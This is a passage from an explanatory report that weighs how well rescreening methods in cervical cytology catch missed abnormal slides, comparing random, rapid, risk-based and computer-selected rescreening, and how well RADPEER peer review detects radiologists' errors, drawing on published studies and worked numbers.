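| **Second reader who recognises 27 percent** | | |
| Errors found in a year, on average | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Chance of none | 51% | 26% |
| Chance of 2 or more | 15% | 39% |

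Even with a perfect second reader, a supervisor who investigates everyone with five or more errors will overlook the worse reader 44 percent of the time and investigate the better one 11 percent of the time. With the realistic second reader, the worse reader has a clean record for the year about one time in four. Her record is worse than her colleague's in only 53 percent of years, and in the rest they tie or his is worse.

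If the supervisor wants a 90 percent chance of identifying the worse reader and no more than about a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing the better one, she needs about five years of 10 percent samples with a perfect second reader, or more than 18 years with the realistic one. Even rereading every negative slide for a year wouldn't be enough, because the realistic second reader would still overlook most of the errors.

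Gill complained that laboratories did not know how to compare one cytotechnologist's results with those of the whole laboratory, so they could discipline people unfairly. He recommended a chi-square test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The test would prevent some false accusations, but most weak readers would pass it because the data needed to identify them would still be missing.

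Gill also cites a laboratory that "rescreened" 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. He treats this as self-delusion, but there may be an innocent explanation. Sixty-five people reading at the legal maximum could get through only about 400,000 slides in three months, so the laboratory is unlikely to have reread 200,000. If 200,000 was the number they read the first time, a 10 percent sample would include about 300 slides per person. At a yield of 0.3 percent, chance alone would leave about 40 percent of them with no errors found. If the laboratory did reread all 200,000, Gill is right, because it is very hard to believe that half the staff had no errors.

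Random samples are better at detecting very poor readers. In *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, individual cytotechnologists at McGill University in Montreal caught between 64 and 100 percent of abnormal slides. Some read only a few hundred slides, so part of that range must be due to chance. But someone who did miss 36 percent would have 9 errors in a year's sample, on average. A perfect second reader would find at least five errors about 95 percent of the time, and the realistic one would find at least two about 70 percent of the time.

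The McGill study also tested a simpler measure, the share of slides that each cytotechnologist reported as abnormal. This measure covers every slide the person reads and needs no second reading. In one eight-month period, when the laboratory caught 85 percent of abnormal slides, people who reported more abnormalities also tended to catch more of the abnormal slides they read (the correlation was 0.83, where 1 is perfect). In the next period, the laboratory caught 88 percent and the correlation fell to 0.28. With 11 people in the first period and 15 in the second, neither correlation is very precise. Still, it makes sense that the measure works best when readers miss many abnormal slides, because those misses noticeably reduce the number they report.

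### What the defenders had right

In the title of their 1994 paper, Krieger and Naryshkin called random rescreening practical and effective for both large and small laboratories. They had a good case that it was practical, since a laboratory had managed it for 15 years and at least a million slides without special equipment or anyone having to decide which slides looked risky. The claim that it was effective is harder to defend if "effective" means catching misses, especially for small laboratories, whose samples contain hardly any.

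CDC defended random samples as the only way to calculate a laboratory's FNR, whereas Renshaw and colleagues concluded that routine rescreening can't be used for this. The two positions are closer than they sound. A random sample keeps the choice of slides from distorting the result, but it doesn't account for errors that the second reader also misses. The 10 percent rule provides a fair sample, but a laboratory also needs to know the reviewer's sensitivity to calculate its FNR.

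Gill suggested that a laboratory that knew its reviewer sensitivity could correct the result by dividing the number of misses found by that figure. In the 50,000-slide example, this turns the 7 misses back into 25 and the FNR back into 20 percent. Using the 27 percent from the AutoPap trial would not be good enough, because given the range of 16 to 42 percent, the corrected FNR could be anything from 14 to 30 percent, before allowing for chance variation in the sample.

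A laboratory could test how well its second readers catch errors by planting known misses among the slides they reread. Koss objected that experienced staff learned to recognise planted slides, but this may be avoidable. In the mammogram experiment described in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers slipped extra cases into the ordinary work of a 14-radiologist practice, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. A glass slide with someone else's ink marks is harder to disguise than a set of images, but a laboratory could clean and relabel it.

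### Do unpredictable checks keep readers alert?

The last argument for random rescreening is that it improves the first reading. A cytotechnologist who knows that any slide might go to a colleague has a reason to read all of them carefully. Utagawa and colleagues thought the 10 percent review performed poorly and asked why only a tenth of women should get the extra care, but they also wrote that it "is supposed" to maintain cytologists' attention during monotonous work. They reported no measurements of that effect, and neither the yield studies nor the AutoPap trial tested it.

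Even a small effect could matter. The laboratory with 250 misses catches about 7 of them by rereading. If the prospect of a check led its cytotechnologists to miss 243 slides instead of 250, lowering their FNR from 20 percent to 19.4 percent, that would help just as many women. So the yield of random rescreening may not include most of its benefit.

There may also be no such benefit. American laboratories have had to reread 10 percent of their negative slides since the federal rule took effect in 1992, and the first readers in the AutoPap trial still missed roughly a fifth of the abnormal slides, though they might have missed more without the checks. The threat of being caught is also weak. With a 10 percent sample and a reviewer sensitivity of 27 percent, a given miss has less than a 3 percent chance of being caught, so a cytotechnologist who makes 50 errors a year hears about one or two.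 After a few years she may reasonably conclude that nobody is likely to catch her. And if she misses abnormal cells because she is tired, knowing about the check won't help much. Gill thought the way to sustain attention was to take frequent breaks.

A direct test would compare laboratories that use random checks with similar ones that don't. To detect a fall from 20 to 19.4 percent reliably, each group would need about 80,000 abnormal slides, so it would have to read about 3 million slides in total. A smaller study could detect a large effect on attention, but would probably miss one just big enough to double the programme's value.

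## Quick looks at every slide and full looks at chosen slides, 1991 to 2013

A random tenth of the negative slides contains about a tenth of the misses, however good the second reader is. Laboratories tried two ways around that limit. British laboratories re-examined every negative slide, but for only about a minute each. Some laboratories elsewhere kept the full second reading and tried to pick the slides most likely to have been misread, using the patient's history, an HPV test or a computer's ranking.

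### A minute for each slide

According to *Whole, Turret and Step Methods of Rapid Rescreening* (Montemor, Roteli-Martins and colleagues, 2007), Baker and Melcher introduced rapid rescreening in 1991. A second reader glances over every slide the first reader called negative. If she sees anything suspicious, she stops, and the slide goes for a full reading.

Nobody can examine a whole smear properly in a minute, so the reader either covers all of it too fast or covers part of it at normal speed. In the "whole" pattern, she sweeps across the entire slide. In the turret pattern, she alternates horizontal and vertical moves, tracing a line like castle battlements, and in the step pattern she crosses the slide in a staircase. The turret and step patterns skip many cells, but she views the rest slowly enough to recognise an abnormal one. Faraker, who introduced the step pattern in 1993, found 92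 percent of the abnormal slides planted in a series of 500.

Montemor's group got weaker results. Two teams of three experienced readers looked at the same 1,000 consecutive slides, 58 of them abnormal, for one minute per slide, timed by a colleague. One team had trained in the three patterns for three months and flagged 47 to 51 percent of the abnormal slides, depending on the pattern. The other had only a brief introduction and flagged 32 to 47 percent. The step pattern caught the most abnormal slides in both teams, though the differences among the trained readers were small enough to be due to chance.

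Severe abnormalities were much easier to spot. The trained team flagged all eight high-grade slides with every pattern, but only about 30 percent of the ASCUS slides. These were ordinary slides, including many that any first reader would have caught. Slides that a first reader has already missed are harder, so neither this experiment nor Faraker's shows how many of those a quick look would catch.

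By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96 percent of those in England used the method, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020), a review of the Welsh screening programme. The time per slide varied between the Welsh laboratories. At least two of them planted known abnormal slides among the negative ones to test whether the reviewers noticed them.

NHS Cancer Screening Programmes' *Laboratory Organisation* (2003) recommended the step pattern at 60 seconds a slide, with a maximum of 50 slides per person per day. Its staffing model allowed 1.45 minutes for each quick look, based on a study of actual work. For every 100 new slides, the quick looks and the one extra full reading they usually led to took 145 minutes, about a tenth of total staff time. Giving every slide two full readings would have raised that total by 71 percent.

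### Five times the misses for twice the work

The NHS guide called rapid rescreening more effective and more cost-effective than a full reading of a random tenth of slides. It cited a meta-analysis that Arbyn and Schenck published in 2000, which pooled 14 studies and found that quick looks at 10,000 slides turned up about 18 abnormal ones, including 7 with SIL or worse and 2 with high-grade SIL. Seven of their sources also had older figures on full rereading of random samples. From these they calculated that quick looks at every slide would find 4.7 times as many abnormal slides as a full reading of 10 percent, 5.6 times as many with SIL and 7.9 times as many with high-grade SIL.

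Those ratios also show how much less a quick look finds than a full reading. If the two were equally good, a quick look at all the slides would find ten times as many misses as a full rereading of a tenth of them. A ratio of 4.7 means that a quick look finds about 47 percent of the misses that a full second reading of the same slides would find. For high-grade slides the share is 79 percent, which fits Montemor's finding that hurried readers mostly overlook the milder changes. The 79 percent is rough because high-grade misses are so rare, and the figures for full rereading did not come from a direct trial against quick looks.

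The table applies the 47 percent to the laboratory with 49,000 negative slides and 250 misses. It assumes that a full second reading detects 27 percent of misses, as in the AutoPap trial, and takes five minutes.

| | Full reading of a random tenth | Quick look at every negative slide |
|---|---|---|
| Slides looked at | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| Hours of work | about 410 | about 900 |
| Misses found, out of 250 | 7 | 32 |
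| Hours per miss found | about 60 | about 28 |

Part of the gain comes from working longer. If the laboratory spent the same 900 hours on full readings of random slides, it would read about 22 percent of them and find about 15 misses. On these assumptions, rapid rescreening would still find about twice as many, rather than five times as many, but it would leave about 218 misses undetected.

In the meta-analysis, a full reading confirmed fewer than 9 percent of the suspicions raised by quick looks, so laboratories did about 11 full readings for each abnormal slide they found. The rate was lower still at one large laboratory that adopted the method in 1995. Its staff looked again at 285,841 negative smears, flagged 7,650 and issued 228 amended reports, or 3 percent of those flagged. At one minute per look and five per full reading, each amended report took about 24 hours of staff time. Some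 of these corrections mattered, since 31 percent of the women who had a follow-up biopsy had a high-grade abnormality and 42 percent had a low-grade one.

Rapid rescreening measures the false negative rate (FNR) less accurately than random rescreening. Arbyn and Schenck's pooled FNR was 2.0 percent, about a tenth of what the large blinded studies suggest. In the example, 1,000 positives and 32 discovered misses give an FNR of 3 percent, against a true rate of 20 percent. Scaling up the random sample gave 6 percent, which is still too low but closer.

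British programmes nevertheless used quick looks to judge first readers. Castanon reports that, under standards published in 2000, a laboratory was supposed to catch at least 90 percent of abnormal slides and 95 percent of high-grade ones, as calculated from rapid review. A laboratory with poor quick reviewers could easily meet that standard, for the reason Gill gave. The 2013 edition no longer required this measure.

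### Looking before the first reading

A laboratory can also do the quick look first. In rapid prescreening, one reader spends about a minute on a new slide and records whether it looks suspicious. A second person then reads it in full without knowing the result. If only the quick reader suspected something, the laboratory looks at the slide again.

The work is about the same, but the quick reader now sees the ordinary mix of slides, including the obviously abnormal ones. The full reader will catch many abnormal slides independently, so the laboratory can measure how good the quick reader is by checking how many of them she had flagged.

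*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, the McGill study described earlier, used this method on 51,792 smears. Cytotechnologists took about 20 slides at a time, spent 45 to 90 seconds on each and left no marks. If the full reader called a flagged slide negative, the quick reader went back to it and marked the suspicious cells, and a pathologist made the final diagnosis. The study then used the sensitivity of the quick look to correct the laboratory's FNR, much as Gill had suggested.

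Suppose the full readers catch 100 abnormal slides, and the quick readers flag 60 of those plus 6 that the full readers missed. The uncorrected FNR is 6/106, or 5.7 percent. Dividing by 0.6 gives 9.4 percent. This is an improvement, but the correction is accurate only if quick readers recognise the full readers' misses as easily as the slides they caught. The misses are probably harder for everyone, so 9.4 percent is still likely to be too low.

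*Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening* (Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar, 2003) pooled six studies. Quick readers flagged 65 percent of all abnormal slides and 86 percent of high-grade ones. They did better when they spent longer on each slide and worse when they had more slides to read. Only the quick look caught about 3 percent of the abnormal slides, but the confidence interval ran from zero to nearly 6 percent. Schenck and colleagues expected prescreening to perform better than a random 10 percent rescreen, but they did not test the two against each other.

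In a Brazilian study, *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review, and clinical risk criteria*, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) applied both methods and a third to a year's intake of 6,135 smears. The third method, "clinical risk criteria", was a full rereading of negative slides from women whose history suggested a higher risk. The last column divides the misses by the time each method took, with the time for random review set at 1.

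| Method | Misses found | Time spent | Misses per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent random review | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Clinical risk criteria | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| Rapid prescreening | 132 | 2 | 66 |

This is the fairest comparison of the methods because it used the same slides, laboratory and year for each, and the researchers recorded the time each took. Prescreening raised the share of abnormal slides caught from 71.3 to 92.2 percent. Those figures imply about 180 misses without prescreening. Prescreening found nearly three quarters of them, and random review found 4 percent. Choosing slides by risk was a little more than twice as productive per hour as choosing them at random.

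But the first readers in this laboratory missed 29 percent of abnormal slides, which left many for a second reader to find. Two American laboratories working under different conditions saw no benefit. Currens, Nejkauf and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness of rapid prescreening and 10% rescreening in liquid-based Papanicolaou testing*, studied 3,567 liquid-based tests, in which the laboratory suspends the cells in fluid before putting them on a slide. Adding prescreening to the routine reading did not catch more abnormal slides than adding a 10 percent rescreen. The researchers thought their first readers were already too good for prescreening to help much, because the laboratory had standardised its diagnoses. They also suggested that the two methods catch different kinds of mental error. Their explanation is plausible, but at the rate in CDC's example, 3,567 tests would contain only about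 18 misses, so chance could have hidden a large difference.

The other negative result is less convincing. *Rapid prescreen of cervical liquid-based cytology preparations* (Frable, Pedigo and colleagues, 2012) reported an error rate of 7.0 percent for prescreening (50 of 712 slides) at an academic medical centre with many high-risk patients. The laboratory's usual programme reread a random tenth of negative slides, plus all those from women with an abnormal history, and had found misses on 0.9 percent (37 of 4,045 slides). The researchers judged the usual programme more reliable.

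The 7.0 percent are abnormal slides that the quick reader passed and the full reader then caught, so they caused no wrong reports, whereas the 0.9 percent are slides that the first full reader got wrong. A quick look can miss many abnormal slides and still be worth doing if it catches some that the full reader misses.

### Choosing the women

One simple way to choose slides by risk is to choose them by clinic. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) compared 11 clinical sources by how often their smears were abnormal. The share with SIL or cancer ranged from zero at one source to 43 percent at another. The laboratory then reread all negative smears from sources where more than 20 percent of results were abnormal, and 5 percent of the negative smears from the other sources. The false negative fraction was 5.9 percent among the chosen slides, compared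 with 3 percent in a random 10 percent sample.

The readers may have been no worse with slides from the high-risk clinics. Even with the same miss rate, a larger share of negative reports will be wrong where more slides are abnormal. If readers miss 20 percent of abnormal slides everywhere, they will miss 10 of the 50 abnormal slides among 1,000 from a clinic where 5 percent are abnormal. They will report 960 slides as negative, and about 1 percent of those reports will be wrong. Among 1,000 slides from a clinic where 30 percent are abnormal, they will miss 60 of 300 and report 760 as negative, so nearly 8 percent of the negative reports will be wrong.

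This doesn't matter to a laboratory that wants to catch misses. About twice as many turned up per slide, and the women concerned benefited whatever the cause. The comparison would mislead only someone who used it to judge the readers, or who expected the same gain at a laboratory whose clinics all have similar patients. The doubling is also close to Tavares's result per hour. British experience was less encouraging. NHS Cancer Screening Programmes advised against rereading slides from selected high-risk women, and cited a 1995 study by Baker, Melcher and Smith that found no significant difference when laboratories did so.

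A positive HPV test is a more precise reason to reread a negative smear. *Focused rescreening of NILM Pap slides from women ≥30 years of age* (Sturgis, Schaaf and Tickman, 2013) presents rereading the negative smears of HPV-positive women as an enhanced form of quality control. At CellNetix, a Seattle laboratory, 26,501 women aged 30 or over had both a Pap smear and an HPV test over nine months. Cytotechnologists had called 1,096 of the smears negative although the HPV test was positive. Rereading changed 13.9 percent of these to ASCUS or worse, and 2.8 percent to low-grade SIL or worse. The laboratory's ordinary quality control over the same months changed 0.3 percent of slides to low-grade SIL or worse.

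By that measure, the laboratory needed to reread about 36 HPV-positive slides to find one such lesion, compared with about 330 slides under its ordinary programme. If the ordinary rate applied to all the negative slides, roughly 25,000, about 75 of them were such misses. The HPV-positive women, 4 percent of the total, would account for about 31 of these. Most of the others would be outside the chosen group, so even a very good criterion for choosing slides can leave many misses undetected.

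The ninefold difference is probably too large. Women with a positive HPV test were more likely to have lesions, so choosing their slides was useful, but the rereaders also knew about the positive test, which could have led them to call a doubtful cell abnormal. About four fifths of the changed reports were for milder or uncertain abnormalities, where such knowledge is most likely to affect the decision. A fair test would mix the HPV-positive slides with others and hide the test results from the rereaders.

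The benefit of rescreening also depends on what the doctor will do anyway. Narkcham, Mody and colleagues, in *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, examined 3,618 reread tests from 2016 to 2019 from women who later had biopsies. They concluded that rescreening had a low yield now that laboratories could identify the type of HPV. If a woman will have her cervix examined because she carries a dangerous type, finding a few abnormal cells on her slide adds little.

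US laboratories must reread the old negative slides of women who have just received a serious diagnosis, and these slides yield the most misses for the number reread. By Inhorn and Shalkham's figures, a laboratory had to reread about 7 of them to find a miss, compared with about 140 random slides. But this comparison is the least useful for learning how to prevent harm. The later diagnosis picks out women who probably had a lesion earlier, and the rereader knows what to look for, which makes faint signs easier to see. The rereading also happens too late to correct the original report before the woman relies on it. These slides may still be a laboratory's best teaching material, because its readers can see exactly what they overlooked.

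### Three methods in São Paulo

Comparisons of these methods can easily mislead, as the trial at São Paulo's Adolfo Lutz Institute shows. Utagawa and colleagues examined 4,184 samples from 2002 to 2004. They reported finding abnormalities in 20.7 percent of samples with a list of risk criteria, 2.5 percent with rapid rescreening and 0.6 percent with a 10 percent random review. The risk criteria therefore appear to be eight times as good as rapid rescreening and more than thirty times as good as random review.

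The 20.7 percent isn't a count of misses, because the list included slides on which the first reader had already seen a lesion, as well as previous abnormal smears, a history of viral infection and bleeding after the menopause. Three cytologists reread all 1,117 selected samples, and 865 were abnormal. The researchers concluded that the method was good for teaching and for grading lesions correctly but not suitable for preventing false negatives.

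The other two percentages do concern negative slides, but both appear to use the same denominator, which favours rapid rescreening. The random review found 22 abnormal slides, which is 6 percent of the 370 that the reviewers read and about 0.7 percent only if one divides by all 3,067 negative slides. Rapid rescreening covered all 3,067, and the reviewers flagged 297. A closer reading showed that 77 of these were abnormal and another 32 were unfit for diagnosis.

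At the rate in the random sample, the 3,067 slides should have contained about 182 abnormalities that a full reading could find. The quick looks found 77, or 42 percent, close to the 47 percent implied by Arbyn and Schenck's ratios. The four cases of high-grade SIL in the random sample suggest about 33 in all the negative slides. The quick looks found five of these, or 15 percent, compared with the 79 percent implied by the meta-analysis.

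Four cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Given chance alone, the expected total could be anywhere from about 9 to 85, so the quick looks could have found more than half of the high-grade slides or only 6 percent. In addition, all 22 abnormalities in the random sample were among its 198 liquid-based slides, with none on the 172 conventional smears. Chance would almost never produce this split if misses were equally common on both kinds, so scaling up from the whole sample may be misleading.

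The researchers fixed each quick look at 60 seconds, but recording the result and changing the slide brought the total to between 1.5 and 4.25 minutes. All 3,067 quick looks would have taken roughly 80 to 220 hours, and full readings of the flagged slides about 30 more. At the 6 to 7 minutes the paper gives for an ordinary reading, the random review would have taken about 40 hours. On these estimates, quick looks found between 0.3 and 0.7 abnormal slides an hour, and the random review found about 0.55. Neither method was clearly more productive per hour in this laboratory, although quick looks found more misses in total.

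### Letting a computer choose

Two machines gave American laboratories another way to choose slides for rescreening. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, approved the quality-control version of AutoPap in September 1995. AutoPap scans slides that cytotechnologists have called negative and estimates how likely each is to contain abnormal cells. The laboratory chooses a threshold that sends the top 10, 15 or 20 percent for a full human reading.

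According to a 1999 summary from AHCPR, a US government agency for health research, the top 10 to 15 percent should contain 70 to 80 percent of the slides that human readers had missed. In the laboratory with 250 misses, that would be 175 to 200 slides, compared with 25 in a random tenth. But a human still has to find the abnormal cells, and in the AutoPap trial, people who reviewed the slides the machine selected found only about a quarter of the misses.

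PAPNET uses a neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples, to search each slide for suspicious cells and display up to 128 images of them. A cytotechnologist looks through the images and decides whether to put the slide under a microscope. AutoPap only narrows down which slides to search. PAPNET also narrows down where to look on each slide, which should help most when a slide contains very few abnormal cells.

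O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues (1998), in *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, tried PAPNET on 5,478 smears from US Air Force clinics. PAPNET screening identified 1,614 slides (29 percent) for microscope review, which found possibly abnormal cells on 448. Eleven reached a panel of three cytotechnologists and three pathologists, who reclassified five as ASCUS and one as a similar uncertain change in glandular cells. None of the six showed SIL, although follow-up found a low-grade lesion in the woman with the glandular change.

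The staff looked at 269 slides under the microscope for each one they reclassified, which is about what random rescreening often requires. But human readers had already called every one of these slides negative twice, so a laboratory that used PAPNET straight after the first reading would presumably find more errors. The trial fairly tests whether PAPNET adds anything to two human readings, but it is a poor test of whether PAPNET could replace the second.

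O'Leary's group estimated that each extra uncertain finding cost between $5,825 and $33,781. For six findings, the total is about $35,000 to $203,000, or $6 to $37 for each slide in the trial. They expected each additional low-grade SIL to cost three times as much as an uncertain finding, up to about $101,000. Many low-grade lesions disappear without treatment, so spending even that much would not reliably improve health.

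Brown and Garber (1999) estimated how much AutoPap, PAPNET and ThinPrep, a liquid-based method of preparing slides, would lengthen women's lives. They pooled eight studies of how many more abnormal slides these technologies could detect, then modelled a group of American women who had smears from age 20 to 65. The technologies added between 5 hours and 1.6 days to average life expectancy and cost $30 to $257 more per woman. The gain is an average across many women who gain nothing and a few who avoid an early death.

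In Brown and Garber's model, AutoPap was the cheapest way to improve survival at every screening interval, but a year of life saved cost $7,777 if women had smears every four years and $166,000 if they had them every year. Yearly smears already protect well against a single missed abnormality, so better reading adds less. Screening every three years with any of the three technologies saved more years of life, at lower cost, than ordinary smears every two years.

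Wales later used computer selection mainly to reduce human checking. In October 2012 its screening programme began using FocalPoint, made by BD, the company listed on the FDA's record for AutoPap. Castanon reports that staff then had to check only about 20 percent of the samples the system identified as negative before issuing a report.

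## Random re-reading of scans under RADPEER, 2002 to 2017

The surest way to find radiologists' mistakes would be to compare each report with what the patient turned out to have. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, explain that doing this for all of radiology would take too long and cost too much. The profession settled for checking whether a second radiologist agrees with the first. The American College of Radiology started RADPEER in 2002 to collect these second opinions, offered it to physician groups in 2003 and added an electronic version in 2005, according to Abujudeh, Pyatt and colleagues (2014), in *RADPEER peer review*.

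RADPEER uses a comparison that radiologists already make. A radiologist reading a new scan usually looks at the patient's earlier scan of the same area and may form an opinion of a colleague's report on it. If she scores that report, her score counts as a review. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page stresses that this requires no additional interpretation.

This means RADPEER adds little work, but it restricts the sample to patients who come back. Someone who has only one chest X-ray is never included, whether he stayed healthy or died of something the radiologist missed. The review also happens after the first report has gone out, often months later, whereas a cytology laboratory must re-examine the smears in its 10 percent sample before reporting their results.

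Practices decide for themselves how much to review. In Diagnostic Imaging's *The Future of Radiology Peer Review* (2014), Robert Pyatt, who chaired the College's RADPEER committee, said his own practice sampled 1 to 2 percent of its volume. Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania asked its radiologists for about six reviews a day, or 5 percent of their workload. Some practices let software pick the scans. In others the radiologists pick, and some took the first two after lunch. Pyatt advised radiologists who pick their own scans not to look at a case before deciding to review it.

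Much of the demand for RADPEER came from hospitals, which need a peer review programme to get accreditation from the College or from the Joint Commission, a national body that accredits hospitals. Hospitals also use peer review in credentialing, when they decide whether a doctor may practise there. By early 2014, more than 17,000 physicians in 1,100 groups were using RADPEER.

### What the scores mean

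The original scale had four points. In 2016 the College merged the top two.

| Score | Original scale | Scale since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer agrees with the report | The same |
| 2 | Reviewer disagrees, but radiologists would not usually make this diagnosis | An understandable miss |
| 3 | Radiologists should usually make this diagnosis | Radiologists should make this diagnosis most of the time |
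| 4 | Radiologists should almost always make this diagnosis | No longer in use |

The number rates how easy the finding was to see or interpret, not how much it mattered to the patient. The American College of Radiology later added letters for clinical significance, with "a" for a disagreement unlikely to be significant and "b" for one likely to be. In the College's *RADPEER User Instructions*, an early lung cancer that is visible on a chest CT only in retrospect scores 2b, while a 3-centimetre thyroid mass on the same kind of scan scores 3a. False alarms are also scored, so if a radiologist mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung and a newborn gets a chest tube, the score is 3b.

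Some of the distinctions are subtle. Missing a small bleed under the brain's outer covering scores 3b, but it scores 2b if the bleed is beside the membrane above the cerebellum.

Researchers often call any score of 3 or 4 "clinically significant", which is misleading. The ten such cases in O'Keeffe's pilot included one of reduced blood flow to part of the heart, but also an old spinal fracture, an unchanged, harmless-sounding calcified spot on a shoulder blade, and a horseshoe kidney, a variant that people are born with. Published yields therefore probably overstate how many serious misses reviewers found.

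### One strong disagreement in a few hundred scans

The pilot ran for about seven months in outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada. Software chose at random from earlier scans relevant to the cases radiologists were reading, and ten radiologists completed 1,705 reviews. They disagreed with 12 reports and gave 10 of them, or 0.6 percent of all those reviewed, a score of 3 or 4. The pilot left out CT and MRI, where disagreement is more common. One of the paper's three authors worked for the company that made the software.

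The same researchers later published a much larger count. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Siminoski and Davis, 2016) covers 29,044 reviews in a private outpatient practice with 66 radiologists. Reviewers disagreed with 0.69 percent of reports (about 200) and gave a score of 3 or 4 to 0.42 percent (about 120, or one in every 240). Three quarters of the disagreements were missed diagnoses.

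MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston ran both random and voluntary review from November 2010 to March 2013. *Comparison of Error Detection Rates in Mandatory vs. Voluntary Professional Peer Review*, by McEnery, Riley and Steele, describes how software prompted each radiologist to review randomly selected earlier scans until her reviews equalled 5 percent of the cases she read. She could also review any other earlier scan. The last row of the table counts the scores with a "b".

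| | Random, prompted | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 46,391 | 77,723 |
| Any disagreement | 515 (1.1%) | 1,843 (2.4%) |
| Score of 3 or 4 | 164 (0.35%) | 834 (1.07%) |
| Likely to be clinically significant | 138 (0.30%) | 722 (0.93%) |

The voluntary reviews were three times as likely as the random ones to record a disagreement that probably mattered. In many of these cases, the radiologist had presumably noticed the error before deciding to file a review, so the difference doesn't show that radiologists can tell in advance which scans a colleague has misread. McEnery and colleagues similarly argue that people will interrupt their work to record a mistake but are less likely to do so to record that a colleague was right. They consider the random figure the better estimate of the discrepancy rate and the voluntary system an efficient way to report errors that someone has already seen.

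Neither system came close to recording every significant disagreement. Radiologists at the hospital read 1.01 million studies in that period. If colleagues had reviewed all of them and disagreed as often as in the random sample, they would have scored about 3,000 disagreements as likely to be clinically significant. This is a rough estimate because the sample included only scans of patients who had come back. The two systems together recorded 860 such disagreements, 84 percent of them through the voluntary system.

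### What other second readers found

Outside reviewers who re-read random samples found far more errors. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013), a panel of experienced academic radiologists reviewed 200 to 300 randomly selected cases for each of 42 radiologists in five group practices, more than 12,600 readings in all. The panel judged that 3.5 percent of the readings had missed an apparent finding or contained a gross error. Rates for individual radiologists ranged from under 1 percent to over 7 percent.

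Merritt and Baram-Clothier put this at up to ten times the rate under RADPEER. The foundation that ran the reviews had an interest in showing that external review works better, and academic specialists may be too quick to fault general radiologists. The practices and types of scan also differed. But the mix of scans probably can't explain most of the gap, because MD Anderson, a cancer centre that presumably reads many CT and MRI scans, had a lower rate than the Edmonton clinics.

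If the panel's error rate is correct and applies to a department that reads 100,000 scans a year, the department makes 3,500 such errors. A 5 percent random sample contains 175 of them. If RADPEER reviewers give a 3 or 4 to 0.42 percent of the sampled scans, they record 21 errors. On these assumptions, reviewer sensitivity is 12 percent, less than half that of the second readers in the AutoPap trial, and the department learns of fewer than 1 in 150 of its errors.

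*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covered 46 studies in which a second radiologist read the same images. It excluded screening and the supervision of trainees. Rates of significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4 to 22 percent. The lowest rate came from a study in which specialists re-read 1,081 emergency head CTs and found four clinically significant errors. The highest came from a children's hospital, where specialists had major disagreements with 22 percent of the reports on 773 cases referred by other hospitals.

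Most of that spread probably comes from which patients and readers the studies chose. Referred children are more likely to have something complicated, and the studies often treated the specialist's opinion as correct, so every disagreement counted as an error by the first radiologist. In two Norwegian studies the first reader chose which CT scans a colleague should check, probably the harder ones, and the colleague made clinically important changes to 14 percent of the abdominal reports and 9 percent of the chest reports.

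Two large studies in the review are closer to RADPEER. In one, groups of radiologists discussed 11,222 randomly selected CT, MRI and ultrasound cases and agreed that 2.7 percent of the reports should change. In the other, a quality-control team re-read 11,094 studies from six departments and disagreed with 4.4 percent. Both figures may include milder disagreements than a RADPEER 3, so it's fairer to compare them with MD Anderson's 1.1 percent total than with its 0.35 percent. They are still two and a half to four times that total. The first study is especially informative because its reviewers were also colleagues reviewing a random sample.

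A high discrepancy rate doesn't necessarily mean that many patients are harmed. In a study of abdominal CT after injuries, second readers disagreed with 30 percent of the reports, but this changed the care of only 2.3 percent of patients. In a study of cancer patients, major disagreements occurred in 17 percent of cases and treatment changed in 3 percent.

### Why colleagues record so few disagreements

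#### The reviewer has seen the first report

Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, tested second readings made without any knowledge of the first. At a Montreal hospital, they randomly selected 119 head CTs that one of eight neuroradiologists had already read. They hid the first report and put each scan back into the next day's work as if it were new. The readers knew a study was under way, but fewer than 1 percent of their patients were in it, so they couldn't guess which ones.

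For 18 of the 119 scans (15.1 percent), one report contained a clinically relevant finding that the other left out, or the two reports disagreed about how a disease was developing. For example, one reader might report that a tumour had come back and the other might not mention it. The researchers had expected a rate of about 5 percent. With so few scans, the true rate could be from about 10 to 23 percent. Many of the patients had complicated conditions, including brain tumours. Most of the discrepancies made little difference to treatment.

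Guérin and colleagues thought their figure was high mainly because the second readers could not see the first report. They cite a meta-analysis of CT studies in which second readers had major disagreements with 2.0 percent of reports when they could see the first report and 12.1 percent when they could not. The 12.1 percent figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 29.4 percent, and the blinded studies may have differed in other ways. But a sixfold difference is hard to dismiss, and it makes sense because someone who knows what a colleague concluded will tend to check whether that conclusion is reasonable and may not search the images for anything else.

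A RADPEER reviewer also has to report on the new scan, which is her main task. But the low yields are more surprising because she has hindsight, like a cytologist rereading old slides after a diagnosis. If a tumour is obvious on the new scan, she knows where to look on last year's images.

#### Easy scans are quicker to review

Critics of RADPEER have long suspected that busy radiologists skip the complicated earlier scans and score the simple ones. In the Edmonton pilot, software chose the cases, but reviewers still left 24 percent of them undone, and one reviewer completed only 26 percent of theirs. Some cases were left undone for innocent reasons, such as old images the system could not retrieve.

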